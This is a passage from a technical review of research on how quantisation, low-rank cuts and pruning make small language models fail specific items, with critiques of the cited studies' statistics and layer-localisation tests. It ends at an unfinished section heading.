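The role-binding set has 200 matched pairs. An invented example would be "The nurse thanked the pilot. The person who gave thanks was the", paired with a text in which the pilot thanks the nurse.

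Deng ran the compression experiments on this set with Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and reports the difference between structural damage and quantisation in all three. The clearest figures come from a low-rank cut of the middle layers of Qwen2.5-3B, where items that flipped had a typical dip of 0.97, against 0.66 for those that did not. The correlation between dip and flipping was 0.33.

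On the main set, middle low-rank compression was a control, expected to make high-dip items fail no more often than others. On role binding, in a model of the same size, it selectively made high-dip items fail.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlations on role binding were 0.07 to 0.12. With 200 items, a correlation must reach about 0.14 to differ reliably from zero, so these results hardly count as a replication. Attenuation gave a correlation of 0.37 in the same model.

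The table sets out what Deng found at each depth.

| Structural damage | High-dip items fail more when it is late | High-dip items fail more when it is in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank cut, main set | Yes | No clear difference |
| Low-rank cut, role binding | No separate figures | Yes, in Qwen2.5-3B |
| Blocks removed | Yes | Not reported |
| Channels pruned | Not reported | Yes |
| Blocks attenuated | Yes | Not reported |

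Only the low-rank cuts on the main set produced different results in the middle and late layers. In every other row, either one depth is missing or damage to the middle layers also selectively affects high-dip items. The evidence supports a contrast between structural damage and quantisation better than one between late and middle layers.

The role-binding results support the quantisation side of that contrast. Rounding to 4 bits left the models with 50% to 70% accuracy on this task, compared with at least 95% on the main set. Deng reports that the dip didn't predict which items failed, even with so many failures. The paper gives no correlation for this result, and the models near 50% may have been guessing.

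Deng also tested four versions of the role-binding items that differed in how much the model had to keep track of. In Llama-3-8B, late low-rank compression flipped 62% of items with a single relation, 64% with a single relation and a distractor, 90% with two relations, and 14% with a relation stated far from the question. Middle channel pruning flipped 19%, 36%, 53% and 10%, in the same order. Deng later discarded the long-distance version because its texts repeated the relation close to the question.

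Items with two relations were therefore the most fragile at both depths. Flipped items again tended to have larger dips (p = 0.0002 for Llama's late cut). But the average dip didn't rise steadily with item complexity, so dip size doesn't explain why items with two relations were so much more fragile than items with one.

These results also show how much a treatment's effect depends on the task. Assuming that Deng used a similar rank in both experiments, a late cut that barely affected Llama on the main set made it fail most of the role-binding items.

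### Margin and wrong-dip as predictors

Deng recommends using the wrong-dip to find items at risk from structural damage and the margin to find items at risk from quantisation. The quantisation advice is based on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models quantised with finer scales, either in the NF4 format or by simple rounding in groups of 128 weights. Items with smaller margins failed more often (a correlation of about −0.30 to −0.35), while the wrong-dip's correlation with failure was only 0.06 to 0.12.

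Deng presents these correlations as predictions of the few failures at 4 bits, of which there were one to four among roughly 270 items. That can't be right. If a share $p$ of the items fails, the largest possible rank correlation between failure and any score is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

With four failures among 270 items, the correlation can be no larger than 0.21 in magnitude. Correlations of −0.30 to −0.35 need at least 8 to 12 failures, so they were probably calculated from the 3-bit runs with grouped scales, alone or with other runs. In those 3-bit runs, 11% to 13% of the answers were wrong. If so, the AUROC was about 0.8 for the margin and at most about 0.6 for the dip.

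An AUROC of 0.8 would be close to the 0.78 that Khan and Tiwari found for 3-bit rounding in their encoder. From the figures, the dip appears to have a weak positive relationship with quantisation failures, or perhaps none. Deng calls these failures "dip-blind", which is a little too strong if it means there is no relationship at all.

Other studies provide strong evidence that the margin predicts failures under ordinary quantisation. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's 9-billion-parameter model, only 16.3% of the questions had a top probability below 0.7. Those questions accounted for every flip from one 8-bit format, 98% of the flips from another, and 86% to 90% of the flips at 4 bits. *The Vulnerability Window* reports an AUROC of 0.927 for the margin in 4-bit reward models, and adding its noise formula didn't improve the ordering.

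The same work helps explain why small models lose more items. In the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 24.9% of comparisons had margins within two standard deviations of the rounding noise, compared with 7.0% at 8 billion parameters. Flip rates under simple 4-bit rounding fell from 12.3% to 1.6% over the same range.

The margin stops being useful once quantisation breaks the model. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) compares 8-bit versions of image and text models made with different conversion tools. For an image classifier whose accuracy survived conversion, the margin predicted which answers flipped with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.97. When conversion changed most answers, the margin failed to predict the flips because confident answers changed too. It could also have been uninformative for Deng's harshest 3-bit copies, which lost about half of the items.

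For structural damage, Deng reports how well the dip predicts failures but not how well the margin does. Without that figure, the proposed division of labour rests on only half of the necessary comparison. Khan and Tiwari measured the margin's performance under several kinds of structural damage to their encoder:

| Damage to the encoder | Share of decisions that changed (%) | AUROC of the intact margin |
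|---|---|---|
| Top 4 of 28 layers deleted | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Top 8 of 28 layers deleted | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 30% of weights set to zero | 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% of MLP units removed | 18.3 | 0.78 |
| 4 of 16 attention heads removed | 27.4 | 0.72 |

Deleting four of 28 layers is close to Deng's late block removal in relative depth. The margin ranked the flips from this deletion almost perfectly, but there were only about six. An encoder trained to choose among options may behave differently from Qwen or Llama, so it is unknown whether the dip adds any information beyond the margin in Deng's models.

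In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Deng also found a correlation of only about 0.08 between an item's dip and how often its answer changed when the preceding text changed. Across 12 models, those with larger dips were less sensitive to such changes. The dip therefore doesn't measure sensitivity to wording, but an item's answer can stay the same when the wording changes and still have too small a margin to stay the same when the weights change.

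### Short stories and different ways of answering

The main experiments compared the models' scores for two words after short, artificial texts. Deng then wrote 96 matched pairs of vignettes with answer options labelled A and B. The models wrote their answers freely, and a program extracted the chosen letter.

This made the task much harder even without compression. Accuracy was 69% for Qwen2.5-7B and 54% for Llama-3-8B. With the late blocks silenced, 50% of high-dip items and 36% of low-dip items flipped, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

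A model may rank the right option highest and still fail to produce its letter. To separate this problem from ranking the wrong option highest, Deng reran the same items and compared the total probability the model assigned to each full answer phrase. Llama's accuracy rose to 85%, and Qwen's to 72%. The dips were also about five times as large with full phrases as with letters.

With full phrases, the dip again separated the items that flipped from those that survived. The table also includes another set of 96 vignettes about role binding.

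| Vignettes | Treatment | Model | High-dip items flipped (%) | Low-dip items flipped (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | Late blocks silenced | Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Original set | Late low-rank cut | Llama-3-8B | 30 | 4 | 0.0009 |
| Role binding | Late low-rank cut | Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 8 | 0.0017 |
| Role binding | Middle channels pruned | Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 21 | 0.0019 |

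Middle pruning caused failures on high-dip items, as it did on the main set, so the link between dip and structural damage isn't confined to artificial sentences.

Some of these results depended on choices in the analysis. Deng normalised the dips for the late cut on the original vignettes. Without that step, Qwen's result was in the wrong direction, and even with it the p value was 0.06. Llama's late cut on the role-binding vignettes gave a p value of 0.054.

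When Deng attenuated the late blocks on the role-binding vignettes, Qwen's flipped items had almost the highest dips in the set. The rank correlation, 0.99 in magnitude, is the most impressive-looking figure but also among the least secure. Its p value is 0.018, which is weak for such a large correlation. If Deng used the same kind of rank test as for block removal, the two numbers together imply that about two items flipped.

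Structural damage caused many more failures when the models had to write their answers, with up to 100% of role-binding items flipping, against 3% to 39% when Deng compared full phrases. On the original vignettes, failures to choose the right letter even tended to occur on items with *low* dips. Deng concludes that compression can break the link between a preference and its expression separately from the preference itself.

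A final experiment tested instruction-tuned models on freely written answers, and a model from the other family judged each answer. Under mild attenuation, with $\alpha$ from 0.80 down to 0.35, both models' accuracy stayed between 73% and 85%, close to the undamaged 74% and 79%. Stronger attenuation lowered accuracy abruptly, to as little as 9%. Deng therefore leaves open whether the dip predicts failures in freely written answers.

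For localisation, how answers are scored matters as much as the treatment. An experimenter who counted only wrong answer letters could attribute the loss of a preference to the late layers when the compressed model still has that preference.

### A limited capacity for late correction

To explain these results, Deng proposes that late layers have a limited capacity to correct the preferences they receive. Structural damage reduces this capacity, so items with large dips, which use more of it, fail first. Quantisation spreads small errors across the whole network and is not especially likely to affect those items.

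Several results support this account. The dip appears in the intact model, so compression can't have created it. It predicts failures under low-rank cuts, block removal and channel pruning, in two model families and on several tasks, so it probably doesn't reflect a quirk of one treatment. Silencing the late blocks barely changes average accuracy and leaves low-dip items almost untouched, which is hard to explain if the late blocks make every answer a little better. 3-bit rounding broke many more items than the late cuts did, but did not disproportionately break high-dip ones.

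The account is also consistent with the failures that follow damage to the middle layers. This damage may strengthen a wrong preference that was already hard to correct. An item that needed most of the late layers' capacity before compression would then need more than they have, even though the late layers are intact.

However, if high-dip items should fail under both late and middle damage, as this extension implies, comparing the two depths no longer tests the account. Deng counts the middle low-rank cuts on the main set as support because they did not clearly affect high-dip items more than others. Under the extension, that result would need a separate explanation.

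Qwen2.5-7B has a much larger causal dip than Llama-3-8B and lost more items when quantised to 3 bits. Deng suggests that low-bit noise uses up a model's capacity for late correction, and that Llama either has more of this capacity or uses it less heavily. If this were the main cause of the failures, the items with the largest dips within each model should have failed first, but they didn't. The two model families also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish why Llama is more robust.

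### Training the wrong preference away

If reliance on late correction makes items fragile, training a model to need less correction should make it more robust. Deng tested this by fine-tuning models on related tasks in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning rewarded only the right final answer. The other method added a penalty whenever the logit lens showed layers between 30% and 85% of the model's depth favouring the wrong answer.

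The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B and 240 new items that shared no verbs, facts or sentence patterns with the training data. The figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Treatment after training | Not fine-tuned (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| 4-bit rounding | 88.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
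| 3-bit rounding | 46.3 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| Late low-rank cut, rank 64 | 93.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Middle low-rank cut, rank 64 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 94.3 |

After the middle cut, models trained with the penalty did about seven points better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones. The penalty model did better in all three pairs of runs, though the size of its advantage varied a lot. It alone was right on 36, 14 and 17 items, and the ordinary model alone was right on 6, 3 and 7 (p = 0.0000028, 0.013 and 0.064). At 3 bits there was no reliable difference in any pair (p = 0.85, 0.50 and 0.07).

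The late cut would have tested late rescue more directly, but both fine-tuning methods brought accuracy to almost 100%, leaving almost no difference to compare. The benefit appeared instead after damage to the middle layers. Deng interprets this to mean that the dip identifies items at risk from late damage, while the penalty repairs the middle layers.

The penalty reduced the dip. Because the penalty acts on logit-lens readings, Deng checked the result with the causal measure, which fell from 0.230 to 0.068 with the penalty but rose to 0.378 with ordinary fine-tuning.

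That increase is hard to explain on the capacity account, because ordinary fine-tuning also made the model much more robust to the middle cut. Accuracy after the cut rose from 69.6% to 87.2% while the dip grew by more than half. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the causal dip also rose, from 0.129 to 0.360, and accuracy after a middle cut rose from 73.2% to 90.1%. Fine-tuning may simply have increased the margins, but Deng doesn't report margins for the trained models.

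Deng also compared five ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B and describes the final dip as a monotonic predictor of accuracy after the middle cut. The figures don't quite bear this out:

| Final wrong-dip | Accuracy after the middle cut (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.66 | 88.7 |
| 0.56 | 85.0 |
| 0.20 | 90.0 |
| 0.08 | 97.5 |
| 0.06 | 97.5 |

The models with very small dips did best, but there is little sign of a trend between 0.66 and 0.20. In Llama-3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning alone kept accuracy at 100% after the cut, so the penalty could not improve it.

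In one run, a model became robust to middle-layer damage even though its middle layers still had the wrong preferences. Deng fine-tuned only the last quarter of Qwen2.5-7B's layers, which can't change what the earlier layers compute. After a middle cut, that model kept 96.3% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for a model trained with the penalty and 78.8% for one trained in the ordinary way. Deng calls this result a single exception.

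## Tests that trace compression damage to layers and weights

Quantising a whole model can make it fail an item it previously answered correctly, even when quantising any one layer alone would not. Researchers use four kinds of test to trace such failures to layers, and these tests can identify different layers for the same item.

### Four tests applied to one item

- A single-layer test compresses one layer and leaves the others intact.
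- A cumulative test compresses one layer after another, usually from the first layer on, until the item fails.
- A restoration test compresses the whole model and then returns one part to higher precision.
- Activation patching runs the compressed model but replaces its internal vector at one layer with the vector that the intact model computed for the same text.

Suppose a three-layer model answers an item correctly with a margin of 1.0. Compressing only layer 1 lowers the margin by 0.6, and compressing only layer 2 or only layer 3 lowers it by 0.3. If these losses add up, compressing all three layers lowers the margin by 1.2, to −0.2, and the model gets the item wrong.

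| Test | Resulting margins | Layer that seems responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Compress only layer 1, 2 or 3 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 | None |
| Compress cumulatively, starting from layer 1 | 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 | Layer 3 |
| Compress cumulatively, starting from layer 3 | 0.7, 0.4, −0.2 | Layer 1 |
| Restore only layer 1, 2 or 3 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | Every layer |
| Patch after layer 1, 2 or 3 | 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | Every layer |

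These results are all valid because the tests measure different things. The single-layer test shows whether damage to one layer is enough to break the item, while the restoration test shows whether the item would still fail without that layer's damage. The outcome of a cumulative test depends on the order of the layers, so it is worth running once from the first layer and once from the last. Because a patch also removes the errors of all earlier layers, a successful patch shows that the later layers still work, but not that the patched layer caused the failure.

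In a real model, the losses don't simply add up. Single-layer results also vary between studies. *MXSens* (2026) measures how far the model's final output moves when one layer is quantised. Early layers were the most sensitive in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but in Qwen1.5-7B the middle layers were. *SliderQuant* (2026) measures perplexity after rounding one layer's weights and activations to 4 bits. In Llama3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, the first and last layers were the most sensitive and the middle layers the least.

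The two studies agree about the first layers of Llama but not about the middle layers of Qwen. They used different Qwen versions, treatments and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement.

### Facts that a model loses at 4 bits

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the most complete use of these tests in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*. They applied GPTQ to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are larger than the models this report counts as small. They tested the models on 39 kinds of fact, using prompts such as "The capital of [X] is".

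The facts that each model completed correctly at 16 bits fall into two groups. The robust subset contains the facts that the 4-bit copy also got right, and the failure subset contains those it got wrong. Accuracy on the failure subset is therefore 100% at 16 bits and 0% at 4 bits. Llama's failure subset has 2,116 of 7,777 facts, or 27%. In the other three models, the share is about 12%, or 497 to 774 facts.

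The cumulative test quantised layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on. Accuracy on the failure subset dropped sharply in Llama and Mistral once the first few layers were quantised, but fell smoothly across the whole network in Qwen3 and Gemma-2. Single-layer tests, which don't depend on the order in which layers are quantised, gave the same split between model families. This makes the early weak point in Llama and Mistral more credible.

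Zhou, Cao and colleagues also quantised one type of matrix at a time, in all layers. The table shows the percentage of the failure subset that each model still got right.

| Part quantised to 4 bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP matrices | 38.0 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| MLP gate and up matrices | 70.7 | 86.6 | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| MLP down matrices | 49.6 | 45.8 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
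| All attention matrices | 53.9 | 61.9 | 46.9 | 52.3 |
| Attention queries and keys | 89.7 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 76.1 |
| Attention values | 54.4 | 65.7 | 69.0 | 61.1 |
| Attention output | 88.6 | 89.7 | 78.9 | 81.8 |

An attention head's query and key matrices determine which positions it reads from, and its value matrix determines what information it takes from them. In Llama and Mistral, the value matrices and the MLP's down matrices were clearly the most vulnerable to compression. Compressing Llama's value matrices broke nearly as many facts as compressing its down matrices, although the value matrices contain only a fourteenth as many weights. Qwen3 and Gemma-2 had no comparably vulnerable part.

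The figures also show why it can be impossible to name a single cause. Quantising only the MLPs broke 62% of the facts in Llama's failure subset, and quantising only attention broke 46%. The shares total 108%, so at least 8% of the facts broke in both tests. In Gemma-2, quantising the gate and up matrices broke slightly more facts than quantising the whole MLP, so errors in the down matrices must have offset some of the errors in the gate and up matrices.

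### Repairs and the controls they need

Zhou, Cao and colleagues returned the first two layers of Llama and Mistral to 8 bits. In Qwen3 and Gemma-2, where no layers stood out, they protected weights from distributions with high kurtosis, meaning many extreme values.

They then added a second repair, which finds the layer with the most confident logit-lens prediction and multiplies its logits by a factor $\alpha$ to strengthen an answer that later layers might otherwise override. The table gives accuracy on the failure subset.

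| Model | 4 bits (%) | First repair (%) | Both repairs (%) | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 67.9 | 75.2 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 66.9 | 81.3 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 40.2 | 79.9 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 33.9 | 64.1 | 2 |

The second repair doubled Qwen3's score. In many of these failures, the right answer apparently ranked first at some intermediate layer but fell behind later. This is the reverse of late rescue and fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that a cut to a late layer can correct answers about facts. If Zhou, Cao and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on the same facts they then scored, the final figures are somewhat too high.

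The first repair may be weaker evidence than it appears that the early layers are responsible in Llama and Mistral. A fact enters the failure subset even if quantisation pushes its margin only just below zero, and, as in the invented example, restoring almost any layer might bring such a fact back. The paper has no comparison in which two other layers return to 8 bits, and it does not report how many facts in the robust subset the repaired models got wrong.

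*The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) compares how much of the quantisation damage disappears when different pairs of layers return to higher precision, and it includes small models. Activation patching had suggested that the first and last MLPs were the main sites of computation, so one test protected those. Another protected a pair chosen by the spread of each layer's weights. The last column gives the best single layer to protect, with layers numbered from 0.

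| Model | First and last MLP protected (%) | Pair chosen from weights protected (%) | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.2 | 45.8 (layers 1 and 5) | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 37.0 (layers 1 and 5) | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2 | 40.6 (layers 1 and 15) | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.6 | 6.6 (layers 21 and 26) | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9 | −0.1 (layers 23 and 24) | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5 | −1.9 (layers 2 and 3) | 31 |

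In Llama, the choice of layers clearly matters. Layer 1 was the best one to protect at all three sizes, which supports Zhou, Cao and colleagues' choice of the first two layers and extends the result to models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. In Mistral, however, the last layer was the best one to protect. The two studies may have measured different kinds of damage, since one counts only lost facts.

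The table also shows that patching is poor at predicting which layers are worth protecting. In six of the nine models tested, protecting the MLPs that patching had identified recovered 13% of the damage or less. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it made the model slightly worse (−4.1%). A layer can be essential to an answer and still tolerate rounding well, and restoring such a layer recovers little.

### Signal degradation and computation collapse

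Zhou, Cao and colleagues argue that quantised models fail in two ways. At 4 bits they found signal degradation, in which the model computes its answer much as before but with less precision. At 2 bits they found computation collapse, in which important components stop working and the information disappears in the early layers.

They repeated the cumulative test on Llama-3.1-8B at 2 bits, leaving all later layers at 16 bits:

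| Layers quantised to 2 bits | Accuracy on robust subset (%) | Accuracy on failure subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 0 | 65.47 | 15.03 |
| 0 and 1 | 41.65 | 5.29 |
| 0 to 2 | 24.66 | 2.50 |
| 0 to 3 | 10.72 | 1.04 |
| 0 to 5 | 2.51 | 0.38 |

Quantising layers 0 and 1 cut accuracy on the robust subset from 100% to 41.65%, even though the 30 layers after them were intact. The facts that 4-bit rounding had broken were again the first to fail. They are probably more fragile, because both subsets received the same damage in the same layers.

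Patching provides the best evidence that 4-bit and 2-bit compression cause different kinds of damage. In the 4-bit model's early layers, replacing the vector at the last token of the fact's subject with the intact model's vector considerably raised the probability of the right answer. The same patch did almost nothing in the 2-bit model, so its later layers couldn't use the intact model's vector even when they received it.

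Other measurements support the same conclusion. At 4 bits, the right answer usually stayed among the five most probable tokens, while at 2 bits it fell to a rank in the thousands. On the failure subset, the cosine similarity between the compressed and intact models' MLP outputs was about 0.8 at 4 bits and close to zero at 2 bits. More than 30% of the 2-bit model's MLP gate inputs had the wrong sign, which can switch a neuron on when it should be off.

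The repairs that worked at 4 bits failed at 2 bits, and so did EoRA, a method that adds a low-rank correction to the quantised weights. The researchers conclude that a collapsed model needs further training.

They are right that the 2-bit model isn't just a slightly worse 4-bit model. But the detailed comparison covers only these two settings, so it can't show whether the change between them is sudden or gradual. The claim that the damage completely destroys the signal is also too strong for the 42% of robust facts that survived 2-bit rounding of the first two layers.

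The researchers don't tie either kind of failure to a particular number of bits. A small model might collapse at a setting that a larger one tolerates. This seems to have happened to Khan and T's 3-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, which scored close to chance. Comparing the items that fail at different depths is informative only if the model hasn't collapsed, because a collapsed model loses nearly everything.

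### Choosing one layer to protect in a small model

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Information Effectiveness for Post-Training Quantization in Small Language Models*, introduced LieQ, a method for deciding which layers of a model below about 7 billion parameters need more bits. It combines three measurements of each layer:

- how much perplexity rises when the layer is removed
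- how much more compact the layer's attention vectors are than those from random, untrained weights
- how much more of their energy lies in the few strongest directions than with random weights

To measure compactness, the method divides each singular value of the layer's attention vectors by their sum, giving shares $p_k$, and computes

$$\text{compactness} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

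This is roughly the number of directions the layer uses. Four equal singular values give 4, and one dominant value gives a number close to 1. LieQ divides each of the three measurements by its largest value across layers and averages the results for each layer. In the main experiments, the layer with the highest average gets 4 bits and the others get 2.

Importance was concentrated in a few layers in the smallest models and spread more evenly in larger ones. If that holds generally, compression damage should be easier to localise in small models.

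The reported benefit of protecting one layer is enormous. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averages 68.2% at 16 bits, 33.7% after 2-bit GPTQ, and 64.5% with LieQ. LieQ therefore keeps 94.6% of the original average, and the corresponding figure for Llama-3.2-3B is 93.3%. (The paper's abstract gives 95.9% and 98.2%, which match the results on just one of the seven benchmarks, PIQA.)

A single layer is unlikely to account for this. The LieQ copy of Qwen3-4B still has 35 layers at 2 bits, whereas two 2-bit layers broke most of the robust facts in a model twice the size. The baselines also look doubtful. Xiao and colleagues report that 3-bit GPTQ raised Qwen3-4B's perplexity from 13.64 to about 134,000, but in Thomas's study it raised the English perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B by only 35%.

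Some other difference between LieQ and the baselines, such as how many weights share a scale, may therefore explain much of the gap. A fair test, which Xiao and colleagues don't report, would compare LieQ with copies that use the same 2-bit method but give the extra bits to a randomly chosen layer.

### A claimed double dissociation between early and late corrections

Thomas makes the strongest localisation claim for small models, based on the trained corrections to the 3-bit Llama-3.2-3B. Correcting only the first half of the layers gave better perplexity than correcting all of them, but worse results on MMLU exam questions. Thomas calls this a double dissociation and concludes that different mechanisms govern the two kinds of damage.

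A double dissociation between the halves of a network would require that correcting the first half improves perplexity more than correcting the second, and that correcting the second half improves exam accuracy more than correcting the first. Thomas reports the first result. Correcting Llama's first half recovered 43 percentage points more of the lost perplexity than correcting its second half. But Thomas reports no exam result for correcting the second half alone, and compares accuracy only between correcting the first half and correcting the whole network.

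The difference in exam accuracy, 9.5% against 17%, may also come from comparing different languages. The 17% is an average over eight languages, but Thomas trained the half-network corrections only for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. In Japanese, correcting every layer of Llama recovered 1.5 of 11.2 lost points, or 13%. In Chinese and Korean it gained 1.1 points each, the smallest gains of the eight languages. If the 9.5% covers only the four languages, comparing both results on those four would show a smaller difference, perhaps hardly any.

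The perplexity results are unstable too. In the main experiment, correcting every layer of Llama recovered 76.4% of the lost Chinese perplexity. In the comparison of halves, the same kind of correction recovered 21.8%. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is much larger than the ten-point advantage of correcting the first half over correcting all layers.

Thomas expected correction to work better in whichever half of the model had the largest quantisation errors. This was true of Llama, but not of Qwen2.5-3B, where the largest errors were in the second half and correcting it worked no better than correcting the first. For Korean, for example, the two halves recovered 70.5% and 73.1% of the lost perplexity. Thomas suggests that Qwen's errors are spread across too many layers for either half to contain them, but the ten matrices with the largest errors are all in the second half.

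The study shows that early corrections help Llama's perplexity much more than late ones, and that perplexity can recover with little improvement in exam accuracy. The second result is unsurprising, because Thomas trained the corrections to predict ordinary text.

### Neurons, attention heads and features

In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for lost facts in individual MLP neurons, the units between an MLP's input and output matrices. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer. They then used the intact model's 300th-highest score as a threshold and counted the neurons that still reached it after 4- or 8-bit quantisation.

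The count fell most in the last layers. The total contribution dropped sharply in the final two layers of Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama3-8B, it dropped in the middle-to-late layers but rose in the final ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that quantisation mainly affects the last layers.

The neuron scores don't show that the weights of the last layers caused the loss. They show where the right answer loses support, and a late neuron with undamaged weights will contribute less if its input is already wrong, as Chang and colleagues' experiments with clean inputs suggest. The scores therefore don't necessarily contradict the early weak point that Zhou, Cao and colleagues found in Llama, since the cumulative test measures where the harmful errors enter.

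Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted the neurons that strongly influence answers to BoolQ, but only in the first, middle and last layers. Quantising to 4 bits raised the number from 4,693 to 4,942 in Qwen2.5-3B but lowered it from 4,111 to 3,765 in Qwen2.5-7B. The number of dead neurons, whose output stays near zero on every input, barely changed in any model.

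Singh and Sajjad count a neuron as influential if its score is above 80% of the highest score in the layer. They suggest that smaller models use more neurons to compensate for the lower precision. But if the strongest neuron weakens, more of the others pass the threshold without contributing more. The counts also don't show whether the same neurons stay influential.

Activation patching can identify attention heads involved in a capability loss without offering a way to repair it. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded activations to 4 bits and tested whether models could still recall a value paired with a key earlier in the text. They traced the damage to a few dozen heads, none of which accounted for it alone. Random noise of the same size caused damage through the same heads. Keeping those heads at 8 bits did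 not repair the loss.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic or pattern. Duan ran the intact and quantised models on the same text, correlated each feature's activity between the two, and counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

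| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M (%) | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| 7 | 86.3 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 62.4 | 51.3 |
| 5 | 38.0 | 27.7 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 12.4 |

The loss is gradual. At 6 bits, every Gemma feature that fell short of 0.9 still had a correlation of at least 0.5.

Duan also pruned both models until their perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit copies. In Gemma, 48.7% of the features did not survive rounding and 61.4% did not survive pruning. The overlap between the two groups (features in both, divided by features in either) was 0.79. That is the highest value possible for groups of these sizes, so pruning also damaged almost every feature that rounding damaged.

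The features' strength in the intact model explains much of this. In Gemma, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activity survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Weak features, like items with small margins, seem vulnerable to almost any disturbance. These measurements come only from layer 12 of Gemma, so they don't show which weights caused the damage. Duan also didn't test whether losing a feature changes any answers.

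Duan reports that 7-bit rounding improved Gemma's perplexity while damaging 18.7% of its features. But the intact model's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 459 under one procedure and 46 under another. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model on the same collection, with a beginning-of-text marker at the start of each passage. Duan's evaluation probably omitted that marker or differed in some other important way, so the improvement may not be real.

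### Super weights

In 2024, Yu and colleagues found that setting a single weight to zero could stop a model with billions of weights from producing sensible text. They called such weights "super weights" and found them by looking for spikes in the model's activations.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the test at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. Setting those weights to zero severely damaged all five models tested. But removing the weights with the largest values had no effect in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, so size alone doesn't identify a super weight.

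These experiments show that a model can depend on a single weight, but they give little evidence about why one item fails and another doesn't. Damaging a weight that nearly every answer depends on causes general failure, whatever the items have in common. If a low-rank cut happens to remove a super weight's contribution, the effect could look like damage to a whole layer. An experimenter can check for this by restoring the known super weights after the cut and retesting the model.

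### Importance on average and importance for one item

Most of these methods rank layers by their average effect on a large body of text. That ranking can be wrong for a particular item. Suppose compressing layer 5 lowers accuracy by four points and compressing layer 20 lowers it by one. Layer 5 is more important on average, but compressing it may not affect the few items that fail when layer 20 is compressed.

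The ranking can also change with the task, so *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) quantises each layer separately to 3 bits and gives it separate sensitivity scores for perplexity, mathematics and the ARC science questions.

Perplexity gives especially little weight to rare knowledge. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested four models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters on factual questions and, for each model, counted how many of the other three could answer each question. With 4-bit activations, the models lost 43% to 51% of their correct answers to questions that none of the others could answer. They lost only 6% to 9% of their correct answers to questions that all the others could answer, except for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 19%. A layer that mattered mainly for rare facts could therefore look unimportant in a ranking by perplexity.

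*Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) describes a calculation that an experimenter could adapt to single items. It multiplies the change that quantisation would make to each weight by the gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change in that weight affects the model's performance on a task. For one item, the margin $g$ could take the place of performance on the task:

$$\Delta g \approx \sum_w (w_{\text{compressed}} - w)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial w}$$

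Adding up the terms within each layer would estimate how much that layer's damage lowers the item's margin. For example, if rounding changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.30 and the gradient is 2, the change lowers the margin by about 0.02.

The estimate assumes that the gradients stay the same while the weights change, which is reasonable for 8-bit rounding but probably not for a rank-64 cut, which changes the weights far more. For low-rank cuts, restoring the original layers is the more direct test. An experimenter could cut the late and middle MLPs, then restore one group at a time. If late rescue is right, restoring the late MLPs should bring back more of the items with large wrong-dips than restoring the same number of middle MLPs. The compared items would need similar margins, because an item that barely failed may come back whichever layers are restored.

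## Rival explanations: fragile items and compensation in the network

Damage to a model's late layers can break an item even if those layers held nothing specific to it. The item may be so fragile that damage almost anywhere would have broken it. Or the damage may have affected many items, and the rest of the network compensated on most of them. Experiments that include small models support both explanations, and each could account for part of what Deng found.

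### Seven kinds of damage and one order of failure

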